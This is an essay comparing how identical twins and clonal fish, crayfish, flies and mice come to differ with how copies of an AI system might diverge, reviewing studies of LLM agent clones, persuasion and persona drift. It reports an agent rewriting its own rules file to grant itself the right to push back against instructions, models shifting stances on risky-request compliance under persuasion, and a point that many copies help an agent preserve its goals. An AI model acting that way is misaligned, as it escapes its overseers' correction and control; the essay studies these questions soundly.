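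The effect on speed lends some weight to the objection that separated human twins may be alike partly because they shared a womb.

On average, fish in the predator's water swam more slowly and spent more time near the refuge. But the lasting differences between individuals were as large as in the control group, and repeatability rose similarly in both groups over the four weeks. In the terms this report uses for values, the threatened fish drifted together without diverging. Each threatened fish's use of the refuge did vary more within a day.

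Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality begins before birth. The mother's effect on swimming speed supports this conclusion, but the evidence from refuge use is weaker. Repeatability of refuge use was low at first and rose above 0.5 by the end of the month, which would also be expected if differences arose after birth. The predator left the spread unchanged, but this does not show that the differences arose before birth, because its scent reached every tank in the system and so gave no fish an experience that its neighbours lacked. Small chance events that affected individual fish during the first weeks could have produced the same result. The researchers also note that other experiments, which measured behaviour only at intervals, have found that predators narrow or widen the differences between individuals.

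### Shells and brains

The marbled crayfish is another clonal species. Vogt, Huber and colleagues (2008), in *Production of different phenotypes from the same genotype in the same environment*, found that crayfish from one batch, raised under identical conditions, varied widely in growth, lifespan, reproduction and behaviour. They also had different numbers of sense organs, and each of several hundred animals had a unique marbling pattern on its shell.

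The marbling on the shells is useful evidence because positive feedback through behaviour is unlikely to cause it. Winning fights may make a crayfish more dominant, but it does not change where the spots on its back are. Vogt and colleagues think the pattern comes from substances that spread and react with one another as the animal grows, so a tiny chance difference in their concentration can determine where a spot forms.

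Experiments on fruit flies extend this idea to the brain. *What makes us different*, a lay article in TheScienceBreaker, describes the best-known one, which Linneweber and colleagues published in 2020. In it, a fly walks back and forth between two black stripes that it cannot reach. Some flies keep to a narrow path and others wander. When the researchers tested them again days later, the flies' scores on the two tests correlated at about 0.75.

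The team linked differences in how straight the flies walked to a group of nerve cells that connect the two sides of the fly's visual system. The number of connections on each side varies by chance as the brain grows. Among 103 flies, those with more lopsided wiring walked straighter. The correlation between lopsidedness and wandering was −0.67, accounting for about 45% of the variance in wandering. When the researchers silenced these cells, the correlation vanished. When they deprived wandering flies of sight in one eye, which made the visual input lopsided, the flies walked straighter.

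The offspring of flies that walked the straightest paths showed the same range of paths as the offspring of flies that wandered most. The differences between flies were therefore stable and had a physical basis in the brain, but they were not inherited.

*A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* studies something a little closer to what an animal wants. Researchers let flies choose between two smells that flies dislike. Individual preferences correlated with small differences at the junctions where smell receptors pass signals to the next layer of cells. The researchers then built a model of 3,062 nerve cells and added random variation to those junctions alone. The model's responses varied in the same pattern as those of real flies, but random variation elsewhere in the circuit did not produce that pattern.

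### Clones compared with ordinary relatives and strangers

Repeatability can show that clones differ from one another, but not whether they differ less than animals with different genes would. In human studies, the twin correlation compares twins with unrelated people. A population of clones has no genetically different animals, so researchers need a second population for the comparison.

Bierbach and colleagues note that their clones varied about as much as the sexually reproducing Atlantic molly, one of the clones' two parent species. Taken literally, this means two clones would differ in activity as much as two unrelated fish, whereas identical twins differ in their values about 70% to 80% as much as strangers do. Similarly, Linneweber's team found no less variation in how straight fruit flies walked in two heavily inbred lines than in a genetically mixed strain.

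Crickets seem to be different, since Gallagher and colleagues cite a recent study in which some inbred lines had lower repeatability. They suggest raising Amazon mollies alongside their sexual relatives in identical tanks. That would be a much better test than comparing Atlantic and Amazon mollies, which relies on separate experiments and on two species that may differ for many other reasons. Until then, the fish experiments can show that animals with the same genome can still differ in lasting ways, but not how much a shared genome reduces the usual differences between individuals.

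### Clones that live together

In 2013, researchers reported that inbred mice, which are almost genetically identical, came to differ in behaviour while sharing one environment. Bierbach and colleagues point out that those mice lived in a group, so it was unclear whether the differences came from inside each mouse or from how the mice treated one another.

A newer experiment by Zipple and his colleagues tests how living with others affects mice by comparing males, which fight for territory, with females, which compete much less. According to WBHM's *Survival of the luckiest*, the team placed around a hundred genetically identical mice in outdoor enclosures, in groups of about 26 two-week-old pups with their mothers. Each enclosure had the same resource zones.

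*Competitive social feedback amplifies the role of early life contingency* (2025) reports that competition among the males magnified the effects of early luck and pushed them onto separate, self-reinforcing life paths. The females showed no sign of this, despite having the same genome and enclosures.

A simple game shows how competition can make identical animals unequal. Two identical male mice compete for a patch of ground ten times. In the first version, each contest is a coin toss. In the second, a winner gains food and confidence, so a mouse's chance of winning equals its share of the wins so far, with each mouse credited with one win at the start. If a mouse wins the first contest, its chance of winning the next rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if it wins again, to 3/4.

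With coin tosses, one mouse or the other wins eight or more of the ten contests only 11% of the time. In the self-reinforcing version, this happens 55% of the time, because every result from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely. After a hundred contests, one more win hardly changes the odds, so a mouse that has pulled ahead tends to stay ahead. An observer who arrived late would see a strong mouse and a weak one and probably assume they had always been different.

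This may explain why living together had no such effect on the mollies. The fish in the 2017 experiment had unlimited food, so an early advantage had little chance to grow. On this reading, living together makes clones diverge only when they compete for something scarce and winning one contest improves the odds of winning the next. This raises the question of whether AI copies that work together ever compete in this way.

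The differences between mice could come from the individual animal or from its place in the group. Reinwald, Ghanayem and colleagues tested this in *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in male mouse societies*. They kept 79 males of one inbred background in groups of nine or ten, reshuffling the groups about every three weeks. Sensors recorded which mouse backed down when two met in a narrow tube and which mouse chased which.

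Both rank and chasing were stable across groups, which suggests that a mouse's rank depends partly on something it brings from one group to the next. If rank came only from chance events within each group, a mouse's position in one group would not predict its position in the next.

That evidence has three weak points. The researchers had repeatedly mixed the mice in their home cages beforehand to familiarize them with one another, so a mouse might keep its rank in a "new" group because some of the others remembered losing to it, and not because it had changed or had always been dominant. The researchers had also deleted a hormone receptor in part of the brain of 26 mice, so the mice were not quite genetically uniform in effect, although the analysis allowed for this. All the mice were adults when the study began, so it can't show when their differences first appeared.

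### Three explanations and how to separate them

The experiments leave three main explanations for differences between clones. The first is developmental noise, or random variation that arises inside the animal as it develops. The second is that the surroundings were never quite identical. The third is epigenetic change, meaning a change in methylation or similar marks rather than in the DNA sequence.

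Experimenters cannot completely exclude tiny differences in surroundings. Bierbach and colleagues list slight variations in water temperature, in smells and in where the food drifted. Their fish also ate two kinds of food, possibly in different proportions. With positive feedback, even differences this small could make the fish diverge.

An experimenter could test this by making the hidden differences bigger. Suppose that small variations in temperature cause half of the lasting variance between fish, and that a fish's behaviour changes in proportion to temperature. Doubling the range of temperatures between tanks would then quadruple that half and raise the total variance to 2.5 times its old value. If temperature is irrelevant, the total would stay the same. The same test would work for food or smells. It would need more animals than the existing studies had, because the 2017 estimate of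 the variance among 31 isolated fish is imprecise, with an interval from about 5 to 36.

Comparing the left and right sides of one animal is a cleaner test of developmental noise. The two sides have the same genes and the same mother, and they develop in almost exactly the same place at the same time, so random differences between them are good evidence of chance during growth. Vogt and colleagues found such differences in their crayfish, and the lopsided wiring in the flies is another example. The fly experiments also showed that the chance difference changes behaviour, which the crayfish experiments did not.

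Epigenetic change is harder to separate from the other two because it may be how they take effect. Bierbach and colleagues note that methylation can vary at random or in response to the surroundings, so a difference in methylation between two clones might be developmental noise in one case and a response to colder water in another. Vogt and colleagues found that crayfish batch-mates differed in their overall methylation, but that alone does not show whether the marks caused any of the other differences. *Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals and Its Role in Invasiveness* makes the stronger claim that the crayfish very likely used such marks to adapt to new habitats, since their genes hardly vary. This argument by elimination leaves out the possibility that a single genome can cope with a wide range of conditions.

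Researchers could get better evidence by sampling the marks at birth, before behaviour can have affected them, and checking whether they predict which fish become fast or slow. Altering the marks directly and measuring the effect on speed would provide stronger evidence still. Gallagher and colleagues propose varying mothers' experiences and following their descendants over several generations, which would show whether a mother's effect on speed lasts beyond her own young.

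The evidence so far supports different explanations for different traits. Chance differences in brain wiring are a well-established explanation for how straight a fly walks. Something that mothers pass on before birth best explains most of the variation in mollies' swimming speed. Why mollies differ in how much they use a refuge is still unknown. TheScienceBreaker's account calls it plausible that chance in brain development also explains some of the differences between people, because humans use the same cellular mechanisms as flies. Such an effect could account for some of the nonshared variation in human twin studies, but nobody has measured how much.

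### How far fish behaviour resembles a value

Swimming speed, exploration and brood size are not values. These experiments show that some differences between clones last, but not that the clones have different priorities. One molly may swim faster than another because its muscles work better, while both would give up the same amount of food to stay safe.

Refuge use comes closer to showing what an animal values, since a fish that stays near shelter gives up time elsewhere. But Gallagher and colleagues did not measure how much the fish gave up, so a strong preference for safety would look the same as a habit of resting by the pipe. The flies that chose between two smells did have preferences, but preferring one unpleasant smell to another is too narrow to count as a priority that guides behaviour in general.

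An experimenter could get closer to measuring values by making clones choose between food and safety. For instance, a tank could hold a little food beside a refuge and more food further away, in water that smells of a predator. The amount of extra food needed to draw a fish out would measure how it weighs hunger against safety. If some fish consistently needed more than their clonal sisters, in different tanks and with different foods, they would differ in a priority and not only in speed. That priority would still be simple, because a fish cannot reconsider it after discussing it with others, as a person can.

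## The argument from twins and clones to copies of an AI

Identical twins and clonal fish start the same and still come to differ, so it is tempting to expect copies of an AI system to do likewise. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Identical twins and clonal animals start the same, yet they develop lasting differences.
2. Copies of an AI system also start the same.
3. Whatever makes twins and clones differ also acts on AI copies.
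4. AI copies will therefore develop lasting differences too, about as large as those between twins and about as quickly.

The evidence for the claim about twins and clones is good, although for clones it is more about behaviour, such as swimming speed, than about values. The rest of the argument is weaker because AI copies diverge at a different point in life, some causes of differences between twins don't apply to them, and they face influences that no twin faces.

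### When the copies part

Identical twins separate when they are a fertilised egg or a small cluster of cells, long before either has a brain or has learned anything. A developer who copies a finished AI system also copies what it has learned, so the result is closer to a woman of forty waking up as two people, both with all her memories.

Developers can also separate two systems at an earlier stage, and the nearest human case then changes.

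| Two AI systems | What they share when they part | Nearest human case | What can still make them differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pretraining runs on the same data with different training seeds | The design of the network and the text it will learn from | Twins from conception | Starting weights, the order of examples, all later training |
| Two fine-tunings of one pretrained model | Everything learned in pretraining | Twins parted after childhood | The fine-tuning and whatever follows it |
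| Two running copies of one finished model | All the weights | An adult duplicated in mid-life | Context, and chance in the choice of words |

None of these matches is exact. Two pretraining runs use the same text, whereas twins raised in one home have different friends and lessons. The training seed is roughly analogous to developmental noise, except that the developer picks it and can reuse it. Twins who separate after childhood already differ by then, but two fine-tunings of one pretrained model start out identical.

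No twin study covers a duplicated adult, but the figures for adult personality allow a guess. In the earlier worked examples, identical twins are 61% as far apart as strangers without the questionnaire's noise, and the real differences between them correlate at 0.83 over five years. A duplicated adult starts with a gap of zero and approaches that figure from below. After t years the gap, as a share of the gap between strangers, is:

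0.61 × √(1 − 0.83^(2t/5))

That comes to 16% after one year, 34% after five and 44% after ten. The formula assumes that differences fade at a steady rate. If part of the gap between twins dates from before birth and never fades, the duplicates share that part and would be closer still. So even if AI copies behaved exactly like duplicated people, the 70% to 80% that twin studies find for values would be the wrong figure to expect, because it reflects everything that has happened to the twins since conception.

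The speed is harder to carry over. One copy may read more in an afternoon than a person does in a year, while another sits idle for a month. Twin data cannot show whether "one year" should correspond to a year of running time, a quantity of text or a number of decisions.

### What keeps copies together

An AI system is copied after training, so every copy inherits the same accidents of training. Copies with frozen weights and empty contexts should have a repeatability of 0, compared with 0.35 for the isolated mollies, because any given answer is equally likely from every copy. All the variation in their answers is therefore within copies. Small differences between copies are possible if they run on different hardware or store their weights at different precision.

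Frozen weights also mean that what happens to a copy after it is made can affect it only through its context. An experimenter could give Copy A's context to Copy B and expect B to behave as A did. Nobody can do this with twins, because a person's experience changes their brain.

Copies can still diverge in values, since a context can hold a lasting priority. A note that a copy reads before every decision for six months guides its choices as a value does, while a conversation deleted the same day does not. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent with a file that set out its personality and rules. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent made 12 of the changes itself. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions, without any change to its weights.

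This single anecdote shows only drift, because there was no second copy to compare. A hundred copies of the same model might all have deleted the same phrase, since the weights shape what each copy writes in its file. But when each copy both edits and follows its own file, small differences between copies can also compound, as they seem to among male mice that compete for territory.

Owners can also reset a copy to its original state, which nobody can do to a twin. If a company clears every context at midnight, no difference between its copies lasts longer than a day. But a company that sells an assistant with a long memory has a commercial reason not to clear it.

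### What drives copies apart

Copies of an AI system can have far more varied experiences than the twins in the studies did. One copy may prepare tax returns in Portuguese while another answers lonely people at night and a third fends off fraudsters. As with twins raised in very different homes, this should make the copies differ more from one another, provided that they respond to their context at all.

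Deliberate retraining has no close human counterpart. A developer can change the weights of one copy and leave the other alone, whereas a parent who wants two children to differ has only example, praise and punishment to work with. After retraining, the copies no longer share the fixed weights that kept them similar, and how far they diverge depends mostly on what the developer does.

Making more copies also raises the chance that one will have values far from the others', though it doesn't widen the average gap between two copies.

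### The most extreme of a thousand copies

Twin studies describe the typical pair. A bank that runs a thousand copies of an assistant has more reason to worry about the least honest one. Suppose that the copies' deviations from their common mean follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gap between two copies is 1.13σ however many there are, but the furthest copy in a given direction moves outwards as the number grows:

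| Copies | Expected position of the furthest copy in one direction | Chance that at least one lies more than 4σ out in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 3% |
| 100,000 | 4.4σ | 96% |

Suppose that σ, the standard deviation of honesty among copies, is a fifth of the standard deviation among people. Two copies then differ on average by 0.23 of a human standard deviation, which is hard to notice. The least honest copy is on average 0.65 of a human standard deviation below the copies' mean in a fleet of 1,000, and about 0.9 below it in a fleet of 100,000. A behaviour that requires a 4σ deviation is very unlikely in any one copy, but almost certain to occur in at least one of 100,000.

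Measurement error makes the lowest-scoring copy look further from the average than it is, because its score partly reflects bad luck on the test. With a reliability of 0.8, the lowest scorer in a thousand has a true deviation of about 2.9 standard deviations, not 3.2.

The assumption of a normal distribution is more doubtful. It suits differences that come from many small, independent influences. A few copies that meet a skilled manipulator, or copies whose early differences amplify themselves, might end up much further from the average than the table implies. Shared drift doesn't change the spread, but it can move all the copies closer to a dangerous threshold.

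Bostrom's argument that an agent can rely on duplicates to pursue its goals is stronger when there are many copies, since an agent with a thousand copies needs only some of them to keep those goals.

### Twin data in the argument over Shard Theory

Twin studies entered the debate about AI in 2022 over a different question, that of where human values come from. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher, had proposed Shard Theory as a step towards AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems values that suit people. In their theory, people learn most of their values through reward, each value is a set of rules of thumb that particular situations trigger, and genes contribute only "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry".

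Pope and Turner's main argument was that genes cannot specify many values directly. For example, each brain forms the idea of death for itself, probably in a slightly different set of nerve cells, so the genome has no fixed place to attach a fear of death.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that this was close to a blank-slate theory and that behavioural genetics had refuted it. Differences in people's values are moderately heritable, and the home usually contributes little to them. He argued that if genes only set up a reward system before birth and learning did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up, but the heritability of intelligence rises. As for the missing address, the genome can build a spine without first locating a finished one.

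One of several replies to Miller was that twin studies almost always recruit their pairs within a single culture, so a small effect of the family home doesn't show how much the surrounding culture shapes values. This objection is right, and it weakens his argument from small family effects, though not his point that values are heritable.

Pope's rough guess was that genes explain about half the variance in values. His theory was that they do so through the reward system, which goes on influencing learning throughout life and may differ from person to person. He thought the successful breeding of tame foxes supported this. He also argued that if people inherit somewhat different reward functions, genetic differences should show up more clearly as they grow up. He compared this to a new reinforcement-learning program (one that learns by trial and reward), which acts at random at first, so its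 reward function has no effect on what it does. With training, its behaviour reflects the reward more and more.

Turner added that mathematical ability is heritable although our ancestors were never selected for algebra. Genes might affect it by adjusting how certain parts of the brain learn. The replies answer Miller's main objection to Shard Theory. But Pope said that the theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, so the twin data can't be strong evidence for it either.

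Steven Byrnes, whose picture of the brain Pope and Turner had drawn on, gives the fullest version of this answer in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He believes that personality depends more on genes than on parenting, and also that people learn their goals and preferences during life from a random start. He thinks these beliefs seem to conflict only because people make two extra assumptions.

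Byrnes thinks people keep learning after childhood, adjusting to whatever their inner reward function favours, at home, then among friends, then at work. Over the years they try enough jobs, places and companions to find the patterns of behaviour that suit them, even if their parents had hidden those patterns or made them unappealing. He grants exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias. A reader of his post pointed out that there may be too many possible patterns to explore in one lifetime, so early experience could still fix some things for good.

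The other assumption is that parents control the reward. Byrnes describes a child who enjoys defiant thoughts but whose parents praise obedience. The child feels that enjoyment at the exact moment of each thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day. The parents give praise a few times a day, sometimes after the child has misbehaved without getting caught, and the child may not like being praised.

If Byrnes is right, identical twins have the same inner reward function, which keeps drawing them towards similar lives. That would help explain why the gap between their values seems to level off. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured anyone's inner reward function, and a twin correlation of 0.50 doesn't show that such a function exists.

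Miller's main evidence has little bearing on AI copies because it concerns differences between people with different genes, and copies have the same weights. The objection about culture applies more strongly to copies, because they all went through the same pretraining. Comparing them with one another cannot show how strongly that pretraining fixed the values they share.

Byrnes's account applies only partly to copies of an AI. A reward shapes an AI system only while developers are training it. Once they freeze the weights, the copies stay similar because their weights no longer change. If developers keep training two copies with the same reward, his account suggests that the copies should stay similar or become similar again. If the rewards differ, the copies would have nothing like twins' shared inner reward to make them similar again.

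His point about parents applies poorly to AI developers, who can reward a model many thousands of times and do not depend on it enjoying praise. But developers who reward only a model's output share one of the parents' problems, because they may reward a good answer that the model reached for a bad reason.

### The Four Shell Model

Jeong takes the comparison with genetics much further in his Four Shell Model, which likens an AI's weights, the "Core", to DNA. The shells around the Core are the hardware, the explicit instructions (including any persona), and the wider environment with its accumulated history. He attributes behaviour to the interaction of the Core with these shells, as an animal's traits come from its genes and environment together.

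Jeong ran 720 agents, based on four language models, in a simulated economy where they traded, formed alliances and tried not to run out of resources. Agents that ran on Mistral survived 95% of the time with a citizen persona and 15% of the time with a merchant persona. The persona made little difference to agents that ran on Claude Haiku. Survival also depended on the combination of model and language, although the evidence for this was modest (p = 0.039). An agent's starting position explained up to 49.5% of the variance in behaviour.

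The framework separates the layers, such as weights and prompts, that a researcher would have to hold constant. The experiment suggests that copies of one model may diverge much more readily than copies of another under the same change of circumstances, which is a good reason not to look for one rate of divergence for all AI systems.

Most of the genetic vocabulary adds nothing, however, because researchers could test for an interaction between model and setting without it. The comparison with DNA also hides the most important difference, which is that a genome contains nothing the animal has learned, while the weights contain everything the model has learned. The figure of 49.5% has the same weakness as heritability, because it would change with a different set of models or starting positions.

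Jeong defines a model's sensitivity to personas as the difference between its best and worst survival rates. Mistral's score of 950 needs checking, because two percentages cannot differ by more than 100 points. Survival in a game is also an outcome rather than a value, and two agents with the same priorities could fare very differently if one started in a worse place.

The framework also provides little information about speed. Jeong's scheme for diagnosing models has a layer for change over time, but he describes that layer as still conceptual.

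### Predictions for experiments on copies

If two copies have frozen weights, clearing their contexts should remove every difference between them, and swapping their contexts should swap their behaviour. If a difference remains after both tests, an experimenter should suspect the hardware or the software that runs the model before concluding that the copies have acquired separate characters.

Copies with different histories should end up further apart than copies with the same history. Pairs with the same history are the equivalent of clonal fish in identical tanks, and they show how much difference chance alone can produce. *Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026) compared the two kinds of pair in a synthetic setting, with ten pairs of agents per condition. The pairs with different histories ended 1.87 times as far apart as the pairs with the same history.

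The shape of the curve should show whether differences last. In the model used earlier for twins, a fraction φ of each difference carries over from one step to the next. For copies that start with no difference, the ratio of the gap halfway through T steps to the gap at the end is:

1/√(1 + φ^T)

If differences are permanent, φ is 1 and the ratio is 0.71. If they fade, the ratio moves towards 1, and if they compound, it falls below 0.71. If something steadily drives two copies in opposite directions, the ratio is 0.5. In the synthetic experiment it was 0.66. The gap was growing more slowly over time, but this also happens when differences accumulate without fading, so the result is not evidence that the gap would have stopped growing.

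Fine-tuning could test the reward account. Experimenters could fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model with different rewards, measure the gap between their values, and then train both with the same reward. If a common reward makes minds more alike, the gap should shrink. If the gap stays the same, the earlier training had an effect that the later training does not undo.

Two pretraining runs that differ only in their random seeds should produce less similar models than two fine-tunings of one pretrained model, if the fine-tunings also differ only in their seeds. Comparing these pairs is the closest AI test of developmental noise. If the pretrained models are as alike as the fine-tuned ones, the training text matters far more to their values than random variation in training.

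Finally, in a study of a thousand copies, the furthest copy in each direction should be about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. If one is 6 or 8 away, the averages from smaller studies will be a poor guide to the risk, and the researchers should read that copy's history to find out what happened to it.

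## Experiments on AI copies with identical weights and different experience

Copies of an AI agent with frozen weights can differ only through context and chance. Researchers can therefore give some copies different experiences and compare them with copies that had none, which nobody can do with twins.

### Eight clones and a budget

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran this experiment mainly on the language model Qwen3-122B. Each run used eight agents with the same weights, instructions and settings. In most conditions, each agent also received a private brief about a budget. In the Greenfield scenario, a committee divides a $10 million community grant among five uses, and one brief stresses education while the other stresses wellbeing and green space. In Riverton, a company divides $5 million for its AI transition,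 and the briefs stress either efficiency or staff needs.

In the main condition, the agents formed two groups of four, one for each brief. For 30 rounds they talked in pairs, only within their own group, and kept notes that fed into later rounds. Before and after, each agent answered the BFI-10, a ten-question personality test that has nothing to do with budgets. It scores five traits from 1 to 5: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The researchers added up how far each of an agent's five scores had moved, ignoring direction, for a total between 0 and 20.

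The table shows the average totals. Those for agents without a brief follow from the differences that the researchers report.

| What the agents had and did | Runs per scenario | Average change, Greenfield | Average change, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brief, then 30 rounds of talk | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| A brief, then 30 rounds of writing alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| A brief only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
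| No brief, 30 rounds of talk | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| No brief and no activity | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

With the briefs held fixed, talking increased the total change in trait scores by about 0.92 points in Greenfield and 0.91 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points for each of the five traits. Each trait score is the average of two answers, so this equals about two of the ten answers moving by one point.

Agents that wrote privately about the budget changed almost as much as agents that talked with a partner for the same number of turns. Writing alone produced 75% of the increase from talking in Greenfield and 78% in Riverton, and the remaining differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Most of the effect came from having a long history in the context, even if the agent had written all of it. Interacting with others seems to have mattered much less to these copies than to the male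 mice that competed for territory.

Between the two tests, nothing happened to the agents in the last row of the table, yet their scores moved by 1.19 and 0.98. This noise comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word, which was 0.7 for the personality test. A brief and 30 rounds of talk added only 0.49 and 0.65 to this baseline.

To remove the noise, the researchers repeated the test at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word. Agents that had only read a brief gave exactly the same answers both times, while the answers of agents that had talked moved by 1.23 in Greenfield and 1.09 in Riverton. The history therefore changed the answers, but it is less clear how much it changed the model's underlying tendencies, because at temperature zero a slight shift in the odds can move an answer by a whole point.

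The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. In smaller tests with five other models, the average increase from talking ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4.1-mini to 3.13 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

### Did the clones grow apart?

These scores measure how far each agent drifted from its own earlier answers. They don't measure how much the agents differ from one another, because all eight could move by 1.7 and still end up identical.

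Some of the drift was clearly shared. In Greenfield, extraversion and neuroticism rose relative to the agents that had not talked, and in Riverton agreeableness and openness fell. At temperature zero, the average rises in Greenfield add up to 0.74 out of a total movement of 1.23, so at least 60% of the movement was a net shift of the whole population. In Riverton, the two falls add up to 0.54 out of 1.09, or about half.

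Zheng and colleagues report spread separately, as the ratio of the variance for agents that talked to the variance for agents that only read a brief. The ratio is 0.47 in Greenfield and 4.11 in Riverton. Recomputing the ratios from the published averages for each run shows that they measure how much the average amount of change varied from one run to the next, not how far apart the eight agents in a run ended up. They are therefore not evidence that the agents converged in Greenfield or diverged in Riverton.

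The budgets are better evidence of divergence. In Greenfield, talking widened the gap between agents with different briefs by 7.1 percentage points on education, 6.1 on infrastructure and 4.8 on healthcare. In Riverton, it widened the gap by between 4 and 6 points on three of the five items and made little clear difference to the other two. Agents' vocabulary also grew more similar to that of their own group than to that of the other group. Agents that wrote alone showed no such trend. Copies that work together may therefore become more like their partners and less like everyone else.

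However, a view on how to divide one grant is an opinion on one question, not a value. In the study, the agents diverged in the opinions they had discussed, while the changes in their personality scores were mostly drift.

The researchers also conclude that agents which have talked to one another are no longer independent observations, so a simulation with eight of them is one sample. This is sensible because the agents share a history, but the researchers measured only weak dependence. Within a run, the correlation between agents in how much they had changed was −0.08 and 0.03 for those that had talked and 0.13 and 0.04 for those that had never met.

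### Opinions after debate and reading

Models change much more when another agent tries to persuade them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests, then had them debate a model from another company for ten rounds. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7%. When the other model used persuasion techniques such as appeals to empathy or social norms, the shift was 61% to 73%.

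Reading alone had a smaller effect. Models read up to 80,000 words on political topics and then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control. Grok 4's stated positions shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side, and GPT-5's shifted by 13.5%. When the models searched for material themselves, the shifts were 10.8% and 1.7%.

Geng and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier answers, so these results also measure drift. The divergence they imply between two copies depends on what the second copy was doing. Suppose two copies start with the same answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and an experience changes each answer with probability p. If both copies have the experience and their answers change independently, they will on average disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of the questions.

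| Experience of the two copies | Disagreement, GPT-5 after debate (p = 0.547) | Disagreement, Grok 4 after reading (p = 0.272) |
|---|---|---|
| Both have it and change the same answers | 0% | 0% |
| Both have it, and their answers change independently | up to 50% | up to 40% |
| Only one has it | 55% | 27% |

The middle row gives upper limits because some answers are probably easier to change than others, in which case the two copies will tend to change the same ones. The same amount of drift could therefore leave the copies in full agreement or disagreeing on half the questions. A company that gave every copy the same reading would mostly see them drift together, but it could expect them to diverge if it sent each one to a different opponent.

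Twins' differences develop over years, but most of the change in GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4's stated beliefs came in the first few rounds of persuasion. Their actions kept changing as the conversation lengthened. The experiment was a severe test, because it used safety questions on which the models disagreed at the start and a debating partner that was trying to win. Ordinary work would probably change fewer answers, and an answer to one dilemma is not the same as a lasting priority.

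### Differences that begin by chance

Copies can also diverge when they read the same things and meet the same people. Before answering a hard question, a model often writes out its reasoning, and chance affects every word. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether these chance differences affect what the model writes afterward.

Researchers gave two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, the same cases to think about, such as the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find a hidden enemy among them. For each case, they generated five separate lines of reasoning about, for example, how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf. They then asked for a probability five times after each line of reasoning.

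About half of the variance in the probabilities was between lines of reasoning and half was within them. If each line of reasoning is treated like one fish in the clonal fish studies, the copies' repeatability rose from 0 to about 0.5 once they had written a passage of text from the same starting point. By the square-root rule, two answers that follow the same reasoning are on average 71% as far apart as two that follow different reasoning.

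Random variation in word choice can therefore play a role similar to developmental noise in animals. Suppose one copy happens to begin its reasoning with a player's silence and another with the same player's accusations. Each then builds on its own opening, and the two can reach different conclusions. The difference lasts only as long as the reasoning remains in the context.

The copies still had much in common. Answers that followed one line of reasoning helped to predict decisions that followed another, though usually less well than answers from the same line. The experiment tested beliefs about facts, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, in only two models. It is not known how much a chance difference in wording can change what a copy cares about, but any priority that depends on reasoning the copy writes at the time would be subject to the same effect.

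### How the weights hold copies together

In two studies of AI personas, researchers told copies of a model to act as particular people. The results suggest that shared weights limit how much experience can make copies differ.

For *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 character descriptions that varied in gender, region and personality, and gave them to 11 models. Each persona took a 44-question personality test, read that a life event such as a divorce or a promotion had happened to it, wrote a first-person reflection and took the test again. In checks on eight models, the average trait score moved by 0.100 to 0.237 points after the event and the reflection, compared with 0.025 to 0.080 when the persona just took the test twice.

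A shared event changed the personas in much the same way, so it hardly made them diverge. Their changes on a trait typically had a standard deviation of 0.19 points, compared with about 0.7 for their scores beforehand. If the changes were unrelated to the starting scores, an event would widen the spread only from 0.70 to 0.73.

The researchers say that people vary three to four times as much as the personas, but they appear to have used the spread of people's scores rather than the spread of changes in those scores. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and correlate at 0.8 between two tests, the changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.44, and people would still vary more than twice as much as the personas.

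The models also shared mistakes about how people change. Studies find that people become less conscientious after retiring, but in the typical model 64% of the personas became more conscientious and 7% became less so. One explanation is that all the copies draw on the same learned picture of retirement, whatever character they are playing.

Of these experiments, the second study comes closest to testing values in the sense used here. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, based 1,238 personas on real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona was assigned a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation. Each persona then had about six conversations with other personas on topics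 such as the retirement age and union membership. After each conversation, a summary, including any change of stance, went into the persona's memory.

An AI judge rated the values each persona expressed. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma 4 E4B. The figure for GPT-5's stated beliefs was 54.7%. This difference suggests that broad values may change far less readily than an opinion on one question, although the models and the pressure on them also differed.

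The drift figures are probably too low because the researchers compared the first two conversations with the whole record, including those two. With six conversations, a third of the record is in both samples. The comparison also misses any change within the first two conversations.

Personas can also seem stable because they never took on the assigned values. In the first two conversations, 44.2% of GPT-4o's personas expressed their assigned values, compared with 44.6% and 32.1% for the other two models. The researchers had assigned 10.3% of personas to the traditional and survival ends of the two scales, but 18.4% ended up there with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. Some rare combinations of values also became more common, so the personas did not all converge on the same values.

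If a model's weights pull its personas towards certain values even when their instructions say otherwise, that pull should also reduce divergence between copies with the same instructions and different experiences. Researchers who surveyed such copies could therefore credit them with stable values when they had only returned to the model's default.

### Questionnaires and choices

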